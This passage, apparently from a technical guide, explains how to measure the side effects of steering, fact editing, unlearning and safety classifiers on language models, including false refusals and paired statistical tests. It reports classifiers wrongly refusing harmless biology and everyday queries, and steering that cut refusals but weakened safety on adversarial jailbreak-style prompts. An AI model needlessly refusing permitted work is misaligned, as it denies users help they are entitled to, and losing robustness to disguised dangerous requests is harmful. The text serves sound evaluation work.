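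One way to measure d is to trigger the intervention deliberately when it isn't needed. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) does this with a speech model that listens while it talks. The steering vector was meant to help the model detect interruptions, and the experimenters added it at random moments when nobody had interrupted. An LLM judge's scores for answer quality fell gradually as these false triggers became more frequent. But random triggering may give the wrong value for d, because real gates don't misfire at random. The firm's gate would open more often on a courtroom scene than on a pasta recipe, and the refusal vector may affect the two answers differently. The firm should therefore measure the damage on prompts that actually set off its gate.

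### Near misses

A near miss is an out-of-scope prompt that resembles the target case, such as a request for a chapter of a novel about a lawyer. Suppose 2% of the firm's out-of-scope prompts are near misses, and the gate opens on 40% of them and 0.05% of the rest. It would misfire about 840 times a day, 792 of them on near misses. A test made up of cooking and travel questions would give a false-firing rate of 0.05%, when the true rate is 0.85%.

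Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, but false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry-related queries.

In the pseudonymous test of Fable 5 on 120 MMLU questions, the classifiers blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. The overall figure of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends on the mix of subjects, which the tester chose. An average over ordinary use also depends on its mix of subjects, so it is a poor guide to how often a particular group of users would be blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows that the share of tasks passed to the weaker model varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100%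 on ProgramBench.

Whether the blocked biology questions count as false firings depends on how one defines the target case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. A journalist at Understanding AI set off the classifiers by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Blocking that question is clearly a mistake for someone doing homework, but correct for a classifier meant to catch all of biology. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The firm should likewise decide whether "What does 'tort' mean?" is in scope before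 it counts errors.

A graded gate can open partway on prompts that resemble the intended ones, so its average value on out-of-scope prompts is more informative than a count of how often it opens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tests a gate calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On one model, the gate averaged 0.50 on Natural Questions and 0.31 on TriviaQA, which are also sets of factual questions, but 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.00 on MMLU. Since MMLU also tests factual knowledge, the gate may be responding partly to MMLU's multiple-choice format.

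### New languages, new topics and long conversations

A gate can also misfire when the traffic differs from the examples used to build it. Suppose 10% of the firm's out-of-scope prompts are in Spanish, and a gate calibrated in English misfires on 5% of those but on only 0.1% of the others. The overall false-firing rate would be 0.59%, and precision would be 61% instead of 90%, even if the gate caught legal questions equally well in both languages. Spanish speakers would receive about 85% of the wrongful refusals. A change of topic can have a similar effect, such as when a famous trial leads thousands of users to ask for news summaries. The firm should therefore measure the false-firing rate separately for each language and major topic, and repeat this over time.

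Kramár and colleagues found that classifiers trained on short prompts did not work as well on long ones. A standard design that takes a weighted average over all tokens produced too many false positives on long inputs. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead worked better. Training on long inputs was possible but cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The researchers measured false positives separately on unrelated short prompts, short near misses, multi-turn near misses and long samples of random traffic, and kept the long samples out of both training and threshold selection. A single test set could have hidden the high false-positive rate on long inputs.

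Longer conversations also give the gate more chances to misfire. If it misfires on 0.1% of messages, independently each time, about 5% of 50-message conversations will contain at least one misfire. This makes rates per query and per session hard to compare. Much of the apparent hundredfold gap between Fable 5's figure (under 5% of sessions) and that of Cunningham and colleagues' system (0.05% of queries) could come from counting sessions in one case and queries in the other.

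### False positives on live traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful case because the company measured them on real users' conversations. They block answers instead of steering activations, but the same rates can be used to measure their errors. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. The improved version, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service.

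The better-known figure, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals in 5,000 random conversations with and without the classifiers, which separates the refusals the classifiers add from those Claude makes on its own. The increase was 19 conversations, and Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant.

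Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a shadow deployment, where it ran on real traffic without affecting the answers. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones. The system therefore wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic, but this figure isn't enough to calculate its precision. If harmful queries made up 0.01% of traffic and the system caught them all, its precision would be 20%.

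Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model, measured per conversation, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their version of the older system and 0.050% for the new one, a drop of about a third. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but were easier to attack and cost more to run. The new system's flag rate is very low, but false positives probably fell by much less than 87%.

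### Estimating errors without labels

The firm can count how often its gate fires from a shadow run, but people have to read some of the prompts to find out how often it fires wrongly. On the first day of the example, the gate fires 2,880 times and stays closed 97,120 times. If the firm labels 300 randomly chosen firings and finds that 94 are requests for a legal opinion, it can estimate that about 902 of the 2,880 firings were correct and about 1,978 were false.

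The firm also needs a sample of prompts on which the gate stayed closed. If it labels 1,000 of them and finds one legal question, it can estimate about 97 misses in the whole group. The estimated false-firing rate is then

1,978 / (100,000 − 902 − 97) = 2.0%

and the estimated hit rate is 902 / (902 + 97), or 90%. The false-firing rate is fairly reliable, because a few more or fewer misses barely change the number of out-of-scope prompts. The hit rate is much less certain. If the sample had happened to contain three legal questions instead of one, the estimate would have fallen to 76%, and with none it would have been 100%.

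The firm can reduce this uncertainty by labelling more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and then weighting each group by its true size. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to check a classifier of programmers' security rules for AI coding assistants. Two people independently labelled 60 rules from each of the classifier's three groups, without seeing its decisions. Each labelled rule counted for about 63 rules in the largest group and 2.4 in the smallest. For one of the classifier's two tasks, the estimated precision was 89% (interval 82% to 96%). The estimated hit rate was 67%, with a much wider interval (52% to 87%).

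An LLM judge could label far more prompts than people can, but among prompts where the intervention did not fire, its false positives could outnumber the real misses. If the judge wrongly labelled 1% of ordinary prompts as legal questions, it would report about ten false misses in a sample of 1,000 non-firings that contained only one real miss. A person should therefore check every miss the judge reports and a sample of the prompts it labels out of scope.

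## Choosing the prompts on which nothing should change

A gate's false-firing rate, like any specificity score, depends on which out-of-scope prompts are in the test. The choice of prompts matters even more for system prompts, fine-tuning and global steering. These have no gate whose errors the firm could count, so the firm has to look for side effects by comparing answers before and after the change. Most of the standard tests come from researchers who edit single facts in a model and have worked on this problem for years.

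### Testing one edited fact

Fact editing changes one thing that a model has learned, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, usually by adjusting some of its weights. Researchers often insert false facts, because a model that answers "New York" must have got that from the edit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, describe three standard tests. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, and generalisation is the same share for paraphrases. Locality is the share of out-of-scope prompts whose answer stays the same:

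locality = (1/N) × Σ 1[f′(x) = f(x)]

The sum runs over N out-of-scope prompts x. The original model's answer is f(x), the edited model's answer is f′(x), and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If 188 of 200 answers match, locality is 94%. The formula compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, not with the correct answers, so a wrong answer that stays the same counts as preserved. *HoReN* (2026) applies the formula token by token, so a five-token answer with one changed token scores 0.8 instead of 0. Long answers rarely match word for word, so they need a measure of distance instead.

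In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested edits of this sort with five kinds of prompt. The table shows their results for ROME, a widely used method that rewrites one weight matrix, on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the wanted answer a higher probability than the rival answer. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the rival is "Paris" in the first two rows and "New York" in the others.

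| Test | Example prompt | Wanted answer | Before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | The Eiffel Tower is located in | New York | 20.9 | 99.9 |
| Paraphrase | The Eiffel Tower stands in | New York | 17.7 | 99.6 |
| Neighbouring subject | The Louvre is located in | Paris | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| Other fact about the subject | The colour of the Eiffel Tower is | its real colour | 79.7 | 11.9 |
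| Neighbour, after the edited fact | The Eiffel Tower is in New York. The Louvre is in | Paris | 62.0 | 30.4 |

For most other facts about the edited subject, the edited model gives a higher probability to an answer that makes no sense, such as "New York" for a colour, than to a sensible one. A researcher who tested only neighbouring subjects would miss this and conclude that the edit did almost no damage.

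### Random facts, neighbours and context

Unrelated facts are an even weaker test than neighbours. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and first tested it on zsRE, a set of factual questions in which each edit comes with one unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods. An edit is unlikely to disturb a randomly chosen fact. Accuracy can also miss changes here, because the model got about three quarters of the questions wrong before any edit, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the score.

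Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, which tests each edit on about ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the answer that the edit replaces. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, these would be other things in Paris. If the edit makes "New York" more likely after any question about a location, the model will get these prompts wrong. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score on neighbours from 78.1% to 40.4%, although it had lowered the model's zsRE score by only one point. GPT-J's score on neighbours fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. In one example, after an editing method called MEND changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist.

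Measured locality can depend heavily on the test set, even for a method designed to act narrowly. T-Patcher adds one artificial neuron for each mistake it corrects, which is supposed to activate only when that mistake comes up. When Yao and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, its locality was 96.2% on zsRE but 8.4% on CounterFact. SERAC, which has a separate scope classifier, scored 99.9% and 98.9%.

A low score on zsRE can also be misleading. In Liu, Gao and Wu's *MetaKE* (2026), the best method's specificity after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B was 78.8% on CounterFact but 33.1% on zsRE. If the zsRE score is accuracy, as it was for Meng and colleagues, the original model may have answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so the score doesn't show that two thirds of the answers changed. Readers therefore need the unchanged model's score to interpret a specificity score.

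That baseline matters most when the test changes the context. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited fact in front of each CounterFact neighbour prompt, as in the last row of the table above. Unedited GPT-J's score fell from 83% to 63%, so part of the drop for edited models comes from the extra sentence. The gap between edited and unedited models still grew, from 4 points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for a related method called MEMIT, and from 4 to 9 for a restrained form of fine-tuning. The extra sentence also changed which of the three methods was most specific, from MEMIT to fine-tuning.

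Wang and colleagues traced this failure to attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. After an edit, some attention components focus too strongly on the edited subject wherever it appears, and carry the new answer into sentences about something else. When the researchers restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one of the two failing tests and by 90% on the other. The firm's intervention could fail in a similar way if a user asks about a landlord and then asks for a recipe in the same conversation, and testing only isolated prompts would not reveal this.

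Many methods have poor locality on other facts about the same subject. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, corrected real errors, such as an outdated answer about who is OpenAI's chief scientist, and checked whether answers to questions like "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" stayed the same. On Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged. The rankings also varied by model, with LoRA having the second-best locality on Llama 2 7B but the second-worst on Mistral. Putting the correct fact in the prompt preserved nearly 80% of Llama 3's answers about places, but only about 50% of those about art. The firm can't assume that a method that is specific on one model or topic will be specific on another.

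### Some other answers should change

Locality can only be measured once someone has decided which answers should stay the same. If the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris to Miami, a model should also update the league he plays in and the country he lives in, but not his nationality. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits around this distinction. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an extra sibling. Four of their six tests check changes that should follow:

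- The new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include the new sibling's profession.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include the new one.
- The same should hold for Prince Roger Nelson, his full name.

The other two tests check that Prince still has his sister Tyka and that his mother is still the same person.

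Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a low score on facts like Prince's mother means that the edit did damage. Three editing methods on GPT-2 preserved only 34% to 39% of such facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-J, a larger model. On average, five editing methods correctly updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.7% of those that should not have.

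A locality score can reward the wrong method if it combines facts that should change with the edit and facts that should not. Suppose an edit has ten related facts, four of which should change, and a tester labels all ten as out of scope. A method that changes none of them scores 100%, although it gets four wrong. A method that handles all ten correctly scores 60%.

Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. This is even harder for behaviours, which have no equivalent of the rule that if A is B's sibling, B is also A's sibling. If the firm's assistant declines to say who would win in court, should it also decline to draft a letter telling the landlord that he will lose? The firm has to write a rule for such cases before it starts testing. It could then ask two people to apply the rule separately to a few hundred prompts, and rewrite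 it where they often disagree. Prompts they still disagree on belong in a separate list, because counting them either way would distort the score.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé similarly divided specificity for steering into three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers a behaviour closely related to the target, called the control property. Robust specificity is whether the control property is preserved when the prompts differ from those used to build the steering vector. Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included checks of fluency or general ability, two at least partly checked a related behaviour, and none checked robust specificity.

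They applied this to two problems. The first was overrefusal, or needless refusals, where the control property is declining dangerous requests. The second was a model ignoring a passage in its prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. If the passage says Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas won, steering should make the model answer "Duke". The control property is answering "Arkansas" when there is no passage, and the robustness test checks whether the model still answers "Arkansas" when the passage is about the 1996 championship.

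Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods, none of which uses a gate:

- DiffMean takes the usual difference between average activations.
- LinearProbe trains a simple classifier to tell wanted from unwanted examples, and uses the classifier's weights as the steering vector.
- SSV, or supervised steering vector, adjusts a vector until it makes the wanted answers likely.
- ReFT-r1 trains a single vector both to detect the wanted behaviour and to produce it.
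- PartialOR starts with the direction for needless refusals, subtracts part of what it shares with the direction for justified ones, and removes the result from the activations.

PartialOR protects justified refusals by design. For the other four methods, the researchers added dangerous requests, paired with refusals, to the wanted examples. They also chose each steering strength to maximise compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with dangerous ones. The table gives the overrefusal results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row shows the unsteered model's scores in per cent, and the other rows show the change from those scores in percentage points.

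| | Complies with harmless requests | Same, harder set | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Safe on plain dangerous requests | Safe on adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| DiffMean | +8 | +15 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| LinearProbe | +10 | +32 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| SSV | +4 | −21 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
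| PartialOR | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

Safety on adversarial prompts, shown in the last column, fell by far the most consistently. Goyal and Daumé report a drop of 35% to 55%, expressed as a percentage of the unsteered score, which was itself 55%. It also fell for every method on the other three models, by 5 to 18 points on Qwen 2.5 7B, 8 to 15 on Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 on Gemma 2 2B. Leaving the dangerous requests out of the wanted examples made little difference, so including them did not protect the model against unfamiliar wording.

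The evidence that steering preserved general ability is weaker than the evidence that it reduced robustness. Only SSV on Qwen caused statistically significant losses on the two ability tests, of 29 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. But each test had only 500 questions, too few to rule out a loss of a few points in the other cases.

The paper also suggests that the methods that reduce overrefusal most tend to lose the most robustness. LinearProbe fits this pattern on the easier set of harmless requests. But PartialOR gained 25 more points than LinearProbe on the harder set and lost 5 fewer points on adversarial prompts. With only five methods per model to compare, the trade-off is plausible but not well established.

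The model probably lost robustness because adversarial wording moves the activations of a dangerous request towards those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then has a similar effect on disguised dangerous ones. Plainly worded dangerous requests have activations further from those of harmless requests, which is why testing on them gave a reassuring result.

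The pattern also appears in the second problem, so it isn't limited to refusals or hostile users. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the contradicting passage from 35% to 52–57%. Accuracy without a passage was 49% before steering and changed by between −6 and +3 points. With an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell from 46% to 21–25%, and Qwen's fell from 25% to 1–8%. Steering made the models more likely to use whatever the prompt contained, whether or not it answered the question.

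### Four rings of test prompts

Damage often fades gradually with distance from the target, so a test needs prompts at several distances. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured this for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. They took 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. With all eight unlearning methods they tried on Llama 3 8B, the average loss of accuracy was largest near the target and shrank with distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses.

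The models also did much worse on the exact questions from the original test than on new questions about the same topics, so a developer who checked only the original questions would have overestimated how much the models had forgotten. Paraphrases can reveal this failure, which occurs on prompts the change was meant to affect.

The firm doesn't need hundreds of distances. Four groups of prompts, arranged like rings around the target, would cover the main failures:

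| Ring | Examples | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "He won't return my deposit. Do I have a case?"; the same question in Spanish or late in a long chat | The assistant declines |
| Near misses | "What does 'tort' mean?"; a courtroom scene; a recipe request just after a legal question | Same answer as before |
| Related behaviours | Dangerous requests that it should refuse; medical questions that it should answer with its usual caution | Same behaviour as before |
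| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of real prompts, without the legal ones | Same answer as before |

People should check the near misses by hand, because software that ranks prompts by similarity may pick ones that share words but not meaning. In the data from Rinberg and colleagues, the closest articles to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange include one about an album of that name and one about the colour orange. Prompts on these topics are useful for testing a gate that reacts to single words, but the firm also needs prompts that are close in meaning.

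The firm should also test related behaviours, meaning those the assistant produces by the same means. Its intervention produces refusals, so the obvious ones to test are refusals on other subjects. The assistant might start to decline harmless medical questions or stop declining dangerous requests. The test prompts should include unusual and adversarial wording, which the firm can take from existing safety benchmarks. It should keep some of those prompts out of tuning, because Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

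Each ring needs its own score. Suppose the answers stay the same on 60% of near misses, 80% of related prompts and 99.5% of ordinary traffic. A test with 50 near misses, 50 related prompts and 900 ordinary ones would give an overall specificity of 97%. With 300, 300 and 400 prompts respectively, the same intervention would score 82%. The firm could not tell from either average what to fix. The score on ordinary traffic is the best guide to the total effect on users, because that traffic contains near misses and related prompts in their natural proportions.

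That ring also has to be the largest. If the assistant wrongly declines none of 300 ordinary prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 990 wrongful refusals a day. If it declines none of 3,000, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or 99 a day. A few hundred prompts are enough for the near misses, where the firm is looking for much higher failure rates. The firm should run the unchanged model on the same prompts, including any earlier messages in the conversation. It should also set aside part of each ring until it has finished choosing thresholds and strengths.

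## Measuring how far the answers have moved

After choosing its out-of-scope prompts, the firm has to decide what counts as the same answer as before. Test accuracy stays the same if 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare a changed model with the original. Strict distance metrics count harmless rewording as a change, while loose ones can score an answer as unchanged even if a number in it is now wrong.

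### Identical text

The strictest test is whether two answers match character for character. If they do, the answer to that prompt did not change in that run. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the answer got worse, because one different word early on can lead to a differently worded answer that is just as good.

In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an unchanged Qwen model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. The most common full answer appeared only 78 times, so a test for identical text would report a change in over 92% of comparisons between two randomly chosen runs, even though the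 model was the same.

### The same most likely token

Comparing the models one token at a time keeps an early difference from affecting later comparisons. The tester takes a fixed text, usually the original model's answer, gives both models the same words up to each position, and checks whether they rank the same token first. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses the term "flip rate" for the share of positions where the top tokens differ. Even when the flip rate is low, most long answers can change. If the top token differs at 1% of positions, independently at each position, only about 5% of 300-token answers will be identical.

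The flip rate misses any change that leaves the same token on top, such as a fall in its probability from 95% to 55%. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, a trivial change can swap them and count as a flip. Exact ties, which arise from rounding, occurred at a median of 1.16% of positions in Felicio's data.

The flip rate also counts every token equally. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, reports that replacing single tokens in a Qwen model's answers with plausible alternatives changed the judged outcome for 23.3% of digits but only 3.3% of punctuation marks.

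### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the next-token probabilities instead of only the top token. If the original model gives token v the probability p(v) and the changed model gives it q(v), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token the model could produce. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and their probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%. Then

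KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

The most likely token stays the same. If the probabilities instead moved from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, KL would be only 0.0008, even though the most likely token would change. KL also depends on which model comes first. Swapping p and q in the first example gives 0.044, so a tester has to state the direction.

Testers usually report the average KL over all tokens, which can hide how the change is distributed. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. For a given model and type of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL. Two 100-token answers can have the same average KL of 0.01 with very different distributions. If every token in the first answer has a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest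 have 0, the average square root is 0.01. If the square-root relation also holds for individual tokens, the first answer would have about ten times as many flips.

This makes KL values from different kinds of text hard to compare. When Felicio compared pairs of altered models across different base models and texts, the one with the lower KL had the higher flip rate in 11% of cases. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, this happened in 1% of cases. Total variation was also close to the flip rate, with a median ratio of 1.05. That ratio may not hold for steering, because compression raises the top token's lead about as often as it lowers it, while a steering vector pushes consistently in one direction. The firm should compare KL values only on the same prompts, and could report total variation beside them.

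A weak intervention has a low KL because it does little. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adjusts for this by dividing the average KL by the size of the steering effect. But for small changes, KL grows with the square of the intervention's strength and the effect grows linearly, so the ratio still rises with strength. A fair comparison therefore needs the methods to be tuned until their steering effects are equal.

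KL doesn't measure harm either. Kaplan tested a Qwen model whose weights had been rounded to three bits. Its token probabilities differed more from the original model's on English prose than on difficult mathematics and programming problems, but the quality of its answers fell less on prose, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.11 on the problems. An alternative word is usually as good as the original in prose, but in a calculation it is usually a wrong number.

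### Embedding distance and judged behaviours

An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a whole text. A separate model produces one for each answer, and the distance between two answers is commonly 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace would be close together, while a recipe and a refusal would be far apart. Embedding distance is therefore useful for finding the few answers that have changed topic among thousands that have not. But a single vector can lose small details that matter, as Mitchell and colleagues' classifier did with death tolls, so "You can sue" and "You can't sue" may be close together. A large distance also doesn't show whether the new answer is better, worse or just longer.

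An LLM judge can give results that are easier to interpret. The firm might ask it to rate, from 1 to 4, how strongly each answer recommends consulting a professional. The judge can ignore changes of wording, but it rates only the behaviours the firm has listed. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours, and even a list that long may leave out the one that changed.

The judge should read full answers, because a change may not show in short ones. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B. The probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" to personality questions barely changed, but the model's longer answers had begun to drift off topic.

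Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B towards 36 behaviours. This increased the behaviours on average, but moved about a third of individual answers in the wrong direction. Similarly, if half the firm's recipes became longer and half became shorter, the average length might stay the same. The firm should record the difference for each prompt and look at the spread as well as the average.

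These measures work best together. The firm could compute KL on thousands of prompts, have a judge score a random sample of the answers, and ask people to read the answers that moved most.

### The noise floor

Two runs of an unchanged model also differ, and that difference is the noise floor. Most of it comes from sampling, the random choice of tokens. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every repeat of a prompt at temperature 0.7 produced a new answer. At temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini runs and about 9% of Llama 3.1 8B runs still gave distinct outputs.

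The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In Thinking Machines' example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The number of other people using the service can therefore alter the probabilities slightly and change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

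Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times in batches with other prompts. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where more than one token is plausible. A slight intervention would also change the chosen token most easily in this range, so its effects are hard to tell from noise.

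Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. A firm that runs its own model could accept that delay during testing. It could then check a gated intervention by comparing text, because every answer for which the gate stays closed should match the original exactly.

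In other tests, the firm has to measure the noise floor and compare its results with it. Distances such as KL are never negative, so noise pushes their average above zero. Differences in a judge's scores can be positive or negative, so for an unchanged model they should average about zero. When Kaplan sampled an unchanged Qwen model twice on 220 prompts, the average difference was −0.05 on the seven-point scale (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08), but the standard deviation for single prompts was 0.94. A one-point change in one answer is therefore weak evidence of a side effect, while an average change of one point over 220 answers would be very strong evidence.

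### A before-and-after test

The firm should run the original model twice and the changed model at least once, with the same prompts and settings. The difference between the two original runs is the noise floor. The firm should also alternate between versions on the same server, because Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

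The results apply only to the settings tested. In the same study, Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its results on a test for self-interested behaviour were not detectably different from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. A firm that lets customers switch reasoning off therefore has to test both settings.

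Testing an intervention that should have no effect helps find software errors. In the earlier study, Kaplan included a method of speeding up the model that in theory leaves its output probabilities unchanged, and this exposed two defects in the test software. For steering, the firm can run the steering code with the strength set to zero.

Steering also needs a random-direction control, in which the tester adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector at the same layer. If the random vector changes the answers as much as the steering vector does, the changes probably come from disturbing the model rather than from the behaviour the steering vector represents. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The median significant side effect of their steering vectors was 0.20 to 0.25, so a general disturbance can't explain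 these effects.

A similar control for fine-tuning is to train on the same amount of neutral material, as Kaplan did with correct medical advice. For a system prompt, the control could be irrelevant text of the same length. These controls help identify the cause of a side effect, but users experience the whole difference from the original model, so the firm must measure that too.

Several samples per prompt reduce sampling noise. If D is the variance in the true effect between prompts, S the variance from sampling, K the number of samples per prompt and N the number of prompts, the standard error of the average change is

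√( (D + S/K) / N )

Suppose sampling accounts for three quarters of the variance when K is 1. Taking four samples instead of one for each of 200 prompts would cut the standard error by about a third. Taking one sample for each of 800 prompts would produce the same number of answers but halve the standard error. New prompts are therefore better when they are easy to find, as with ordinary traffic. Repeated samples are more useful for near misses, which people have to write or check by hand.

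### Paired tests

A paired test compares the two versions prompt by prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Suppose the original assistant declines 20 of 1,000 ordinary prompts and the changed one declines 32:

| | Changed assistant declines | Changed assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original declines | 18 | 2 |
| Original answers | 14 | 966 |

If the firm treated the two totals as separate samples, it would get a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A paired test uses only the 16 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the intervention had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

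*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, an unpaired comparison can typically detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, and a paired comparison about 8. A paired comparison that averages over several answers per problem can detect a difference of between 2 and 4 points.

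Paraphrases of the same question are not independent prompts. In the drift study, Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a model produce six versions of each, then calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 30 questions rather than the 180 versions. Treating all 180 as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Testing many behaviours

If the firm tests 67 behaviours at the 5% level and none has changed, it should still expect about three significant results by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Ong and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that a tester reports as real. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

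p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the acceptable share, often 5%. All results up to rank k count as discoveries. For example, suppose that five behaviours have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The fourth does not, although it would have been significant on its own.
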